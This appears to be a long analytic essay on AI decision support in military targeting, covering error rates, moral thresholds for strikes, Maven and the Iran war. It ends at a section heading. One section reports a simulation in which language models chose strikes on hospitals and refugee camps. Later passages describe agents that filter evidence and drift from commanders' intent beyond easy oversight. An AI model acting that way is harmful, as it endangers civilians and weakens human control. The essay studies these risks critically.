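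The army could also have people check the list. If the checkers wrongly drop 10% of the fighters, the result depends mostly on how many false positives they catch.

| List | Fighters | Civilians | Civilian share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program flags 1% of civilians, no human check | 27,000 | 9,700 | 26% |
| Program flags 0.3% of civilians, no human check | 27,000 | 2,910 | 10% |
| Program flags 1%, human check catches 80% of false positives | 24,300 | 1,940 | 7% |
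| Program flags 1%, human check catches 20% of false positives | 24,300 | 7,760 | 24% |

### Why a check has to be independent

Even a diligent officer may catch only 20% of a targeting program's false positives if the officer's check uses the same data as the program. Suppose the program flags a man because his phone is often near the phone of a known commander. The officer sees the same phone records and finds them suspicious too. But the man is a taxi driver who works on the commander's street. A drone crew that watched him pick up passengers all afternoon would probably realise that he drives a taxi.

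The value of a check depends on how much more often fighters pass it than wrongly flagged civilians do. When the check catches 80% of the false positives, 90% of the fighters and 20% of the wrongly flagged civilians pass, so a fighter is 4.5 times as likely to pass. When it catches 20%, 90% of the fighters and 80% of those civilians pass, so a fighter is only 1.125 times as likely to pass. If both groups passed equally often, the check would be worthless no matter how long it took.

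In September 2015, coalition air strikes killed four members of the Razzo family in their homes in Mosul. Haque recounts in Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities* that drones had watched the houses for 95 minutes over three days and recorded unarmed men opening a gate for cars. In its report, the coalition interpreted this as "access control" at an Islamic State site and attributed the absence of weapons to the group's practice of hiding them at such places. The surveillance seems to have raised the staff's confidence, but families also open gates for cars, usually without weapons. Haque points out that evidence which fits a civilian house as well as a military one does not help an attacker verify the target.

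Adding more approvals does not solve the problem if everyone reads the same file. If a second check, independent of both the program and the first check, caught another 80% of the false positives, 21,870 fighters and 388 civilians would remain, bringing the civilian share below 2%. A second officer rereading the phone records might catch almost none. The ICRC thinks relying on one system's output alone is unlikely to satisfy the legal duty to assess the available information, and it wants software that lets users check the output against another source. Staff then have to find out where the other source got its information, because an intelligence report adds little to a program's output if both come from the same intercepted phone.

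### Mistakes that the score does not reflect

Even a well-calibrated score applies only to the question that developers trained the program to answer, using the data it has. Suppose a program compares drone pictures with a database and reports a 0.95 match between a building and an entry for a drone workshop. If one in ten such entries is out of date, the chance that the building is a workshop now is about 0.95 × 0.9, or 86%. Raising the match score to 0.99 would increase this only to 89%, so somebody would have to update the database to improve it much further.

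A confidence score can be wrong when the system is used in a new setting. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that learns to spot flooded buildings in overhead pictures of Houston. It might not do as well in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Operators may not notice the decline, because the program can still produce high scores. Probasco and colleagues therefore want developers to test systems under different operating conditions and tell users where they perform badly.

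Confidence scores are harder to rely on in war because the enemy has a reason to make conditions differ from those in the training data. The ICRC warns that deception can quickly make training data obsolete. If an army bombs buildings that vans visit at night, the enemy may start delivering drone parts in the morning, when bakeries get their flour. A program that learns from the new pattern might then flag bakeries.

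The developers may also have used the wrong definition of "fighter". If they labelled everyone on an armed group's payroll as a fighter, the 30,000 fighters in the example might include 6,000 clerks and rubbish collectors who take no part in the fighting. If the program flags these workers as often as it flags real fighters, 5,400 of the 27,000 people counted as correctly flagged are civilians. Together with the 9,700 false positives, that makes 15,100 civilians, or 41% of the original list. A calibration test would not reveal the extra 5,400 because it uses the same labels, and a human checker who had learned the same definition would miss them too.

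### The expected-value threshold

Suppose now that the commander has a trustworthy probability, p, that a person is a fighter. Rightly striking a fighter gains B, wrongly killing a civilian costs H, and holding fire counts as zero. The expected value of striking is pB − (1 − p)H, which is positive when

p > H ÷ (H + B)

If H is nine times B, the threshold is 0.9. The legal formula of Schmitt and Schauss has the same form. In the example, the average person on the unchecked list has a 74% chance of being a fighter, well below the threshold. The average is 93% after the independent check, which is high enough, but only 76% after the check that reread the same data.

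But the threshold has to apply to each person, because an average can hide weak cases. Suppose that 3,000 of the 26,240 people who passed the independent check each have only a 50% chance of being a fighter. Removing them would take about 1,500 fighters off the list, along with about 1,500 of the 1,940 civilians. Civilians would then make up about 2% of the people left on it.

B must also be the gain over the best alternative. If the army can keep watching a fighter and strike tomorrow, striking today gains only one day. If that day is worth a twentieth of the full B, the threshold for striking today is above 99%, so the commander should wait unless the evidence is overwhelming.

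By the same formula, a commander who is willing to strike at a probability of 0.8 treats wrongly killing a civilian as at most four times as bad as striking a fighter is good. For a commander willing to strike at 0.99, the limit is 99 times. If the scores are calibrated and commanders follow the default cutoff, the engineer who chooses it sets an upper limit on the weight given to a civilian life, though the engineer may regard the choice as technical.

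### Objections to the sum

The workshop example showed that the formula can allow an attack on someone who is probably a civilian if the gain is large enough. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, rejects this balancing, and his minimum of a reasonable belief rules out such attacks whatever the gain. He objects that balancing ignores the differences between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally, and between killing and letting die. A commander who mistakes a driver for a bomber kills him by aiming at him, not as a side effect of attacking someone else.

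Raising H would not meet the objection, because a large enough B can always outweigh it. Haque is stricter about planned killings of people who pose no immediate threat. Except in rare cases, he requires conclusive reason to believe that they are combatants. Many people on a computer-generated list would be at home or asleep when the strike came, so a 93% chance would probably not be enough to justify killing them.

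In *Deontological Distinction in War*, the law professor Kimberly Ferzan (2019) keeps a minimum standard of proof but replaces reasonable belief with a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the person is more likely than not a combatant. She thinks relying on beliefs causes conceptual and practical problems. She also objects to counting the difference between killing and letting die again once the minimum is met, and gives it little weight anyway when soldiers have special duties to protect each other. A 76% chance that a person is a fighter would exceed Ferzan's threshold, but 76% seems low for a planned strike.

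Any threshold that is only a probability is also hard to defend in a besieged town from which most civilians have fled. If 95% of the remaining men are fighters, each has a probability above 0.9 of being a fighter before anyone has looked at him. Few people would accept shooting the next man to come out of a door, presumably because there is no evidence about him in particular. Haque's demand for reliable evidence might rule out the shooting, but only if the share of fighters in the town does not count as evidence about the man. A classifier's score falls between individual evidence and a group statistic, because it uses facts about the individual that matter only because they are more common among fighters.

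Some philosophers doubt that a fixed threshold makes sense. Seth Lazar's *In dubious battle* (2018) considers how people who believe in moral constraints on killing should act without knowing all the facts. He finds insurmountable obstacles to a fixed standard such as "beyond a reasonable doubt", and more promise in building the constraints into calculations of expected value. Christian Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, agrees that thresholds look arbitrary but tries to derive one, and arrives at a threshold of 0.5 in the simplest case.

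### Riskier killings

Lazar's argument in *Risky Killing* (2017) would change the value of H. In one of his examples, a demolition worker called Allie blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. In one version, she had checked the building and put the chance that anyone was inside at 1%. In another, she had heard a voice that might have been a television and put the chance at 80%. Most philosophers would say that the killing itself was equally bad in both versions, but that in the second Allie deserves more blame or was wrong to go ahead given what she believed. Lazar argues that the killing was worse in the second version because it showed more disrespect for Bruce and made his survival depend more on luck.

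The same applies to doubt about whether the victim is innocent. By "innocent" Lazar means that the person has not become liable to be killed, for example by posing an unjustified threat. Some soldiers and almost all civilians are innocent in this sense. As an illustration, he gives killing an innocent person a value of −100 if the killer was certain the person was innocent and −50 if the killer was certain the person was not. The value changes linearly with the killer's confidence between those points.

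Suppose that H is nine times B when the attacker is certain that the victim is innocent, and half that when the attacker is certain that the victim is liable. The expected-value threshold then drops from 90% to about 84%. In this case, a principle that condemns risky killing makes less risky killing easier to justify. But if H is nine times B when the attacker is certain that the victim is liable, and twice that when the attacker is certain that the victim is innocent, the threshold rises slightly to 91%.

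Lazar welcomes the more permissive result. If intentionally killing an innocent person is almost never acceptable, it is hard to see how fighting a war could be acceptable, since armies know that some of the people they aim at will be innocent. Treating the less risky killings as less wrong is one way to avoid pacifism.

Lazar judges a killing by the probability that the killer sincerely and sanely holds. This is a problem when the probability comes from a machine. Suppose a commander sincerely believes a score of 0.9, but the low base rate means that the real chance is 22%. By Lazar's measure, killing a civilian on that basis seems less wrong than if the commander had understood base rates. The commander may have shown less disrespect, but the victim's survival depended just as much on luck, and nobody should be able to make a killing less serious by leaving the commander uninformed.

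Lazar (2015) argues that killing innocent civilians is worse than killing innocent soldiers because an attacker who targets civilians almost always runs a greater risk of killing someone innocent. On this view, a civilian whom a program has confidently marked as a fighter would lose some of the extra protection civilians have over soldiers, through no fault of their own.

### How much risk soldiers should bear

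Attackers can often become more certain by moving closer, but this may endanger soldiers. Haque requires soldiers either to take whatever risk is needed to reach the required certainty or to hold their fire. Once they reach it, they must take further precautions unless the added risk to soldiers would be substantially greater than the reduction in risk to civilians. For example, Haque's rule would require sending a patrol if it would reduce the chance of killing a civilian from 20% to 2%, with a 2% chance that a soldier dies.

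The political theorist Michael Walzer wants soldiers to accept some risk to reduce civilian deaths, as long as this does not endanger the mission. The philosopher Jeff McMahan says the traditional view in just war theory is that soldiers should accept greater risk up to a point, though its supporters disagree about where that point lies.

Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, a retired Israeli general, oppose Walzer's rule for fighting in places such as Gaza. In *Human Life in the War on Terrorism* (2016), they argue that soldiers are citizens in uniform, and that a democracy owes them a compelling reason for every danger it exposes them to. In their view, the mission justifies the risk of fighting the enemy, but not the extra risk of sorting terrorists from their neighbours after the army has warned the neighbours and most have left, at least where the state has no effective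 control. They call that risk "excessive". They also complain that "some risk" is too vague for an army, because each commander would understand it differently.

Avishai Margalit and Walzer had earlier rejected the argument that soldiers need not accept risks for civilians in territory they do not control. They argued that attackers never have effective control of the territory they are attacking, or they would not need to attack it. If Hezbollah seized an Israeli kibbutz, Hezbollah would control it, regardless of whose territory it legally was. If Israeli soldiers would have to accept risks for the civilians there, lack of control cannot be what excuses them from doing so elsewhere.

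Walzer's other reply is stronger. Kasher and Yadlin want armies to warn civilians, and they accept the ban on disproportionate attacks. The warnings and the ban can both make an operation more dangerous for the soldiers, so Kasher and Yadlin are also committed to some risk, and they can't say exactly how much either.

This dispute is mainly about people whom soldiers know, or assume, to be bystanders. When the doubt is about the target's identity, Kasher and Yadlin could accept more risk to soldiers without giving up their principle, because finding out whether someone is an enemy is arguably part of the mission. The dispute also hardly matters for many strikes on targets that software nominates. If the next step is to keep a drone overhead for another day, the extra certainty takes time and equipment but may put no soldier in additional danger.

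### From one strike to thousands

Suppose a force carries out 5,000 strikes, each with a 98% chance of hitting the right person. Every strike is well above the 0.9 threshold, but together they will kill about 100 people by mistake. The campaign is still justified on the expected-value view, because it gains 4,900B and loses 100H, a net gain of 4,000B if H is nine times B.

Whether strikes comply with a fixed limit on risk can depend on how they are grouped into orders. Suppose nobody may act if the chance of killing an innocent person exceeds 10%. Each strike in the campaign carries a 2% chance, so it complies. A single order for six such strikes would not, because the chance of at least one mistake is 11%. A commander could get around the limit by ordering the six strikes separately, even though the same people would die.

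Tarsney tries to avoid this problem by applying moral constraints to each choice separately. That may work for a commander who approves strikes one at a time and learns something new about each target. It helps less with the decision to adopt a targeting program, which is a single choice with thousands of foreseeable consequences. Whoever introduced the program and its checks accepted a list with about 1,940 civilians on it, even though the commander sees one man at a time with a 93% chance of being a fighter.

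An expected-value theorist can accept some other reasons to be stricter about a long campaign. The gain from each strike may shrink, since the 20,000th fighter is likely to matter less than the first commander. If B falls by half, the threshold rises from 90% to about 95%. Mistakes may also have a shared cause. If the errors in 5,000 strikes are unrelated, the number of wrong targets will probably be close to 100. But if a program classifies every ambulance driver as a courier, it will repeat that error against the same group.

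A large campaign also makes it easier to estimate how often the attackers are wrong, because staff can thoroughly investigate a random sample of, say, 300 targets before approving the rest. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition air strikes in northern Iraq and, according to Just Security, found that one in five had killed civilians, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged. Some of the victims were near real military targets, so this is not a rate of misidentification. But an army that underestimates civilian deaths so badly is unlikely to know how often its identifications are wrong.

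### Language models choosing targets

A program can identify a target correctly and still recommend an unlawful strike. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested this with three language models. In each simulation, one model played all six fictional nations in an air conflict lasting 14 turns. Each turn, the model chose three actions for each nation from a menu of 30, which included messages, cyber operations and 15 kinds of strike. Five of these strikes were on military targets, five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps, and five on "dual-use" targets such as ports and power plants, which serve both soldiers and civilians. Drinkall ran each model 30 times, ten times each in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East settings.

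| Model | Civilian targets struck per run (95% confidence interval) | Runs with any civilian target struck | Dual-use targets struck per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | About two-thirds | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | About one-third | 16.83 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | About one-sixth | 14.77 |

LLaMA-3.1 and Gemini-2.5 differed by a statistically significant amount in the number of civilian strikes, but GPT-4o did not differ reliably from either. Both GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5 were significantly less likely than LLaMA-3.1 to strike any civilian target. The region made little difference to strikes on civilian targets.

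Strikes on civilian targets were a small share of the models' actions. Six nations each choosing three actions a turn for 14 turns make 252 choices per run, and LLaMA-3.1 chose a civilian target less than 2% of the time. But the strikes came in clusters. Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90 civilian strikes per run, but all 27 of its strikes came in about five of the 30 runs. Someone who tried the model a few times could easily have seen none and concluded that it was safe.

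The models' choices also became more harmful as the conflict went on. Drinkall used three real attacks to estimate the civilian deaths expected from a strike on each type of civilian or dual-use target, from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Because each estimate is based on so few attacks, the numbers are useful for comparing the models' choices but not for predicting deaths.

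The results may depend heavily on the setup. Half the options on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack, and Drinkall did not test many different prompts. The study had no human comparison group, so it is unknown whether officers given the same menu would have done better. The models played governments rather than advising a commander who could refuse, and newer models have replaced all three. The simulation also did not include uncertainty about what the targets were. The menu identified a hospital as a hospital, so a perfect classifier would not have stopped a model from choosing it.

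## How does decision support change who makes the judgement?

With decision support, the commander can still refuse any strike, but other people decide much of what the commander sees and how it is presented. In the workshop example, an analyst noticed vans at night and nominated the building. The commander could ring the analyst and ask whether a bakery might explain the vans. When a program nominates the building, many of the people who shaped the nomination did their work months earlier, with no particular building in mind, and the commander probably can't ring them.

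Approving commanders never chose every target themselves, but under American doctrine a senior commander sets the criteria for finding targets and analysts apply them case by case. To use software, somebody first has to turn those criteria into training data and settings. The approving commander then no longer decides what counts as a suspicious pattern, or how strong the pattern must be before the software reports it.

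### Decisions before the approval

Arrangements vary between armies and programs, but the work usually divides roughly like this:

| Choice | What it can change | Who usually makes it | Do the rules of engagement bind them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which data count | Whether the clinic that opened two years ago appears anywhere | Intelligence agencies and headquarters, with the contractor that connects the data | Military staff yes, contractors generally no |
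| What the labels mean | Whether a rubbish collector on an armed group's payroll counts as a fighter | Agency staff who define the categories, and contractors who train the models | Mostly no |
| Where the score cut-off lies | How many civilians end up on the list | Developers set a default, which military users may be able to change | Developers no, military users yes |
| The ranking of targets | Which building the commander considers first, and which never | Commanders set priorities and developers turn them into a formula | Commanders yes, developers no |
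| What the screen shows or omits | Whether the commander sees how old a database entry is | Interface designers, and administrators who control access | Designers no, military administrators yes |
| How long review may take | Whether anyone has time to make a phone call | Senior commanders, who set the pace of strikes | Yes |

Rules of engagement do not normally bind a company's engineers, who answer to a contract and to whatever tests the military runs. The rules may also give the officers they do bind no guidance on software. For example, the Sanremo model rules can require two methods of identification, but they do not specify whether two programs trained on the same pictures count as two methods.

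A commander can undo some of these choices by raising the cut-off, asking for the original pictures or allowing another hour. The meaning of a label is harder to change because developers would have to retrain the model. Omissions are even harder to correct because the commander can't see which targets the program left out. Suppose a program ranks the workshop in town first and leaves an isolated parts depot off the list. Striking the depot might have stopped the drones with no risk to civilians, but the commander never gets to compare the two. An article in War on the Rocks calls this the "triage trap".

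Several programs may also work in sequence. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, describes a series of algorithms that pass their flaws on to one another. For example, one program might label a bread van a military truck, and another might link its stops into a supply route. A language model might then summarise the route as evidence of a workshop, giving the commander a summary that seems sensible but is based on the original mistake about the van.

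### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented American example of decision support. Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to bring AI into military work, at first mainly to search drone video. Google left the project in 2018 after employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main partner. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the system using public demonstrations, interviews and unpublished company documents.

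Suppose Maven is monitoring the road when the pickup with tubes under its tarpaulin leaves town. Satellite pictures, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and written reports feed into one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was drawing on 179 data sources in 2024 and has since added more. Computer-vision models, trained to recognise objects in pictures, search the video and put a yellow box around the pickup. An analyst confirms or corrects the label.

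A user then selects the pickup and moves it into a digital workflow, which passes the case from analysts to the people who choose targets and then to the units that fire. The software proposes and ranks aircraft or other weapons, which the user can compare by distance, fuel and time to strike. The request waits for approval from the chain of command. Once someone has ordered the strike, users can watch the result in the same system.

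The demonstrations that CSIS describes give a commander more information about how to hit the pickup than about whether it carries rockets. They compare weapons by distance, fuel and time. The classified version may well show more evidence about the target, but CSIS doesn't mention any display of how often a given label is wrong.

Soldiers helped build Maven. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) studied how the army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it with at least 21 software and AI companies through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Developers worked in 90-day cycles and watched soldiers use the results. When soldiers noticed that an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. Users could also select which algorithms to run. This gave people bound by the rules of engagement some influence over the earlier choices, at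 least in a unit that worked directly with the developers. By September 2026, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), and most of them presumably have no such access to developers.

### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Probasco also reports the most quoted figure about Maven. With roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a 2003 Iraq war cell that had more than 2,000 staff and was reputed to be the most efficient in American history.

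That result came from exercises against practice targets. It measures efficiency, and Probasco gives no rate of mistaken identifications for either cell. The figure of 20 also covers only the targeting cell, not the company engineers or agency staff who supply the models. Some of the work the 2,000 did, such as copying data between systems by hand, has disappeared, but some of the judgement has moved to people outside the cell.

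Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. A single commander would have 3.6 seconds for each. If 20 people split the decisions, each person would have 72 seconds per decision, enough to read a short summary but not to question it.

### Claude and the Iran war

Maven has added large language models to its computer vision. An anonymous official quoted in Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. Palantir supplied Anthropic's Claude for Maven on classified networks, though Anthropic and the Pentagon later fell out over limits on its use. Users can question the system in ordinary language. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer of Maven, told Manson that language models can find patterns across thousands of detections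 and help analysts interpret an enemy's intent.

Interpreting a driver's intent takes much more than recognising a pickup truck, and American rules of engagement leave it to a person to decide whether that intent is hostile. An analyst who asks a model what the driver intends may still make that decision, but will start from the model's answer.

Claude's part in actual strikes is less clear. Sources familiar with American operations told Lyngaas (*The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*) that tools like Claude had sifted data in the Iran war and flagged potential targets for commanders. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, wrote in a sworn court statement that Maven also uses a version of xAI's Grok. Asia Times credits Grok with enabling strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, but according to Spill, Stanley credited Maven's workflows in general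 and did not say when Grok was in use. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which model, if any, helped nominate a particular target.

The scale of the war is better established. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. They had hit more than 13,000 after 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. One of the first day's strikes hit a school in Minab. When Lyngaas reported on the strike, it was unclear whether AI had contributed to the mistake, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November 2026.

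War on the Rocks divides the number of seconds in the first day by the number of strikes and gets about 86 seconds per decision. Over the whole 38 days, the average was about 340 targets a day, or one every four minutes. Neither figure measures how long anyone spent on a target, because several commanders can approve strikes at once and staff had probably prepared many of the first day's targets long before the war. But a careful review at this pace would still need many people. If each target took one reviewer an hour, the first day's list would take 1,000 hours, or 100 reviewers working ten-hour shifts.

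More nominations also increase the work of approving them. Retired Lieutenant General David Deptula recalls in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that early in the war in Afghanistan, the general in charge of Central Command had to approve every bomb. Under such a rule, software that nominated 1,000 targets a day would mostly have lengthened the queue for approval. To turn more nominations into more strikes, a military has to let more people approve them, spend less time on each, or approve them in batches.

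A fast campaign may also run out of good targets. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, relays a report that by July 2026 the head of Central Command was telling Washington that the target list in Iran was mostly exhausted. A program can still produce a list by ranking whatever is left. If the clearest and most valuable targets have gone, the remaining ones will tend to be worth less, so a commander should demand more certainty before striking them, but the evidence for them will also tend to be weaker.

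### Agents that plan and act

In the workflow described above, people move a detection from one step to the next, but an AI agent can take several steps by itself. Developers typically build such an agent around a language model, which receives a goal, plans how to reach it, uses other programs and sensors, checks the results and tries again if necessary. The philosopher Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* that agents which combine and interpret battlefield data would move initiative and interpretation from people to software, so human judgement at that stage would have no real effect.

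In one of Davidovic's examples, a commander suspects that a hostage is on one of several trucks and asks an AI agent in plain language which one. The agent could search all the sensor data, find that three cameras picked up a little blue matching the hostage's clothes, and report a probability. Before language models, developers would have had to anticipate the question.

Davidovic worries that, by taking initiative, the agent also determines when it has enough evidence and when to consult a person. The agent interprets conflicting sources too. If a drone shows four vehicles and a patrol reports a "small convoy", the agent decides what the difference means before anyone sees it. It also divides the commander's goal into smaller tasks and reorders them as conditions change, so the tasks may drift away from what the commander intended. Its memory of past cases can also change how it treats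 new ones. If tree shade once altered the colour of an enemy vehicle, the agent might accept a lower confidence level the next time it finds a vehicle under trees, without any person having changed the threshold.

The argument rests on Davidovic's minimum standard for human judgement, which is that it must be a key part of explaining and justifying why a force struck one target and not another. The main explanation is usually how the data were selected and interpreted. If AI agents select and interpret the data, a person's signature at the end explains very little about why the force struck that target.

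Davidovic compares the approving commander to a prosecutor who receives a file from a police officer. The officer includes evidence that someone resembling the suspect was near the scene and that the suspect owns the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor files the charge, but an innocent person faces trial because of what the officer chose to include.

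Davidovic finds neither testing the agents before use nor supervising them live sufficient. After testing, the agents can change their plans in ways that neither the developer nor the commander intended. During live supervision, they would process too much for a person to follow, so the supervisor would need another AI tool to watch them. The human would then be judging whether the software was performing as expected rather than whether the building is a workshop.

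The prosecutor example supports the claim that a final signature is not enough. But the police officer is human, so the problem existed before AI, and the analyst who wrote the workshop folder could also have left out the bakery. With an agent, perhaps nobody chose to leave it out, and nobody can explain why it is missing. The argument is also weaker where a person can easily check the result. In the hostage example, the commander can look at the three pictures and decide whether the blue is a jacket or a tarpaulin. Davidovic's conclusion that such agents cannot be used justifiably in lethal settings is therefore too broad when the agent reports that it found something and shows the evidence. The conclusion is much stronger when it concerns the material the agent discarded, because no commander has time to search it.

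Davidovic concedes it is unclear how far such uses have progressed. The paper's main example is Lattice, a system from the company Anduril that combines sensor data and recommends actions, but Davidovic knows of no public evidence that a language-model agent runs it. Much of the paper describes what Lattice could do if such an agent ran it.

Some AI agents are already in use. During the Iran war, US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo, built about 33 tools in two weeks and ran them in Maven alongside a Palantir product that coordinates agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*. One tool summarised diplomatic cables about access to bases and airspace, and another condensed a day of aircraft and cargo movements into a report in about 15 seconds. The reported tools support the claim that software now does some of the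 interpreting, but they were for logistics and did not identify targets.

Agent Network, which the Pentagon announced in June 2026, after the 13,000 strikes, is the closest match to Davidovic's argument. In the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and present commanders with options within seconds. Continuous scanning involves initiative, since nobody has to ask a question first, and turning findings into options involves interpretation. Officials add that the network does not autonomously select targets, which may be true of the final selection, but an agent that presents three options has already left out others.

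The announcement says Agent Network will be tested throughout development and fielding, but does not report that it has contributed to a strike. Nor does it mention agents sending drones to confirm a target or lowering a confidence level from memory, so those parts of Davidovic's argument remain forecasts about targeting. They could soon become urgent. In *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), a defence intelligence official told Defense One that many Pentagon offices were starting to deploy agents. The official said that tracking each agent's performance was already a major challenge and that governing all of them would be nearly impossible.

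### What civilians could gain

Human targeting without such software had serious faults, some caused by a lack of time. Retired General Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, recalls in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* that his forces often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, estimated that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

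Software could use some of the time it saves to protect civilians. A program could search 40 hours of video of the workshop and find the two minutes that show children walking out. It could compare every building on a target list with the latest satellite picture overnight and report any that had changed. It could also show the evidence for and against a target on the same screen, which an overworked analyst might not do. War on the Rocks suggests making AI a permanent part of the targeting process, where it would challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds.

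Whether civilians benefit depends on how the military uses the saved time. Suppose 20 analysts work ten hours a day and each target takes ten hours, divided between gathering data and analysing it as Cukor described. They prepare 20 targets a day, with 18 minutes of analysis for each. New software then cuts the time spent gathering data to 12 minutes per target. The analysts could now prepare 400 targets a day with the same 18 minutes of analysis for each. If 5% of nominations are wrong, the number of wrong nominations rises from one a day to 20. The analysts could instead keep to 20 targets and analyse each for nearly ten hours, or prepare 100 with almost two hours of analysis each. The commander who sets the pace chooses between these options.

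Militaries have mostly asked for speed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the main purpose of current systems is to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent it and so don't get them. In Lewis's experience, unchallenged false assumptions often caused civilian deaths, and a program that copies existing tasks can produce the same errors faster.

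Detecting more vehicles helps civilians only if someone also asks who is inside them, as an early Maven strike illustrates. In 2019, American forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the men inside as three farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The US military rejected Barakat's claim.

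Shabibi also examined American strikes in Somalia, where Maven was introduced in December 2017, and found that civilian harm had increased, with no evidence that AI had reduced it. The number of strikes that Maven assisted is classified, so the comparison can't establish that the software caused the increase. But it doesn't support the hope that better detection alone would make strikes safer.

### "Humans make decisions"

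Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth stated the official position to the Senate Armed Services Committee in 2026: "We follow the law and humans make decisions." He added that AI was not making lethal decisions. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that an AI tool's operators and their superiors, not the software, are responsible for using it lawfully.

Taken at face value, these statements mean that no strike goes ahead on a program's output alone, which separates Maven from an autonomous weapon. An officer with formal authority can stop a strike, and investigators know whose approval to examine.

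But the statements could describe very different kinds of approval. Suppose one commander receives 300 nominations and approves all of them in an afternoon. Another receives the same 300, sends 80 back with questions and rejects 50. In both cases a human made every lethal decision. To tell the two apart, outsiders would need to know how many nominations commanders reject, how long they spend on each, and how often anyone looks at the evidence behind the summary. The Pentagon does not appear to have published these figures for the Iran war. Even if it did, a low rejection rate could still mean either that commanders follow the machine when they shouldn't or that analysts had already removed the bad nominations.

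According to Army Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), the Ukrainian researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that an approval button alone does not demonstrate control, because a person may lack the time, information or ability to challenge a recommendation. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that the military has limited ability to find out whether AI contributed to wrongly targeting civilians. The Pentagon had also stopped funding a civilian-harm data platform that might have helped.

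A 2023 Pentagon directive requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not specify what is appropriate. The present division of labour between people and machines may also change. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports that Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, told a conference in Tampa he could see a future in which AI determines what to hit. He said people would first need confidence that it would deliver violence only where they intended.

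Hegseth's claim is also true in a way he probably did not mean, because humans decided what the labels meant, where to set the cut-off and how many targets the staff should process each day. Many of these people never saw the target, and some were not subject to any rules of engagement.

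## Do people correct wrong machine advice or follow it?

People do both. In experiments, they tend to follow wrong machine advice when they are unsure of their own answer and cannot check it, and to resist it when they can see the evidence. Some soldiers also trust a machine less than a human analyst.

Researchers in an experiment write the machine's advice themselves, so unlike outsiders watching a real war, they know which advice is wrong. This lets them look for two opposite errors. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it is wrong, such as bombing the suspected workshop even though drone video shows children walking out. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. Both errors can kill, as when American Patriot crews relied too much on automation in 2003 and when the crew of the USS Vincennes overrode correct data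 from their ship's combat system in 1988.

### Cadets and civilians identifying aircraft

*What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports the most direct test on future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own military or to an enemy. The researchers compared them with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All the civilians had attended university and were 25 or younger, so they resembled the cadets in age and education.

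Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shape of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did five easier rounds and five harder ones, with 10 or 7 seconds for each identification. In most rounds, they answered and then received a recommendation from either an algorithm or a human analyst, which the researchers described as extensively tested or still in testing. They could then keep or change their answer. In the other rounds they received no advice and their first answer stood. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right, so even the "extensively tested" algorithm was wrong about half the time.

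Kahn and colleagues measured automation bias only in the easier rounds where the algorithm gave advice. In the harder rounds, the picture completely hid one of the three features, so participants could not check the advice. In the easier rounds, cadets followed the algorithm to a wrong answer in 20 of 516 trials (3.9%), and civilians did so in 143 of 1,592 (9.0%).

### What the percentages count

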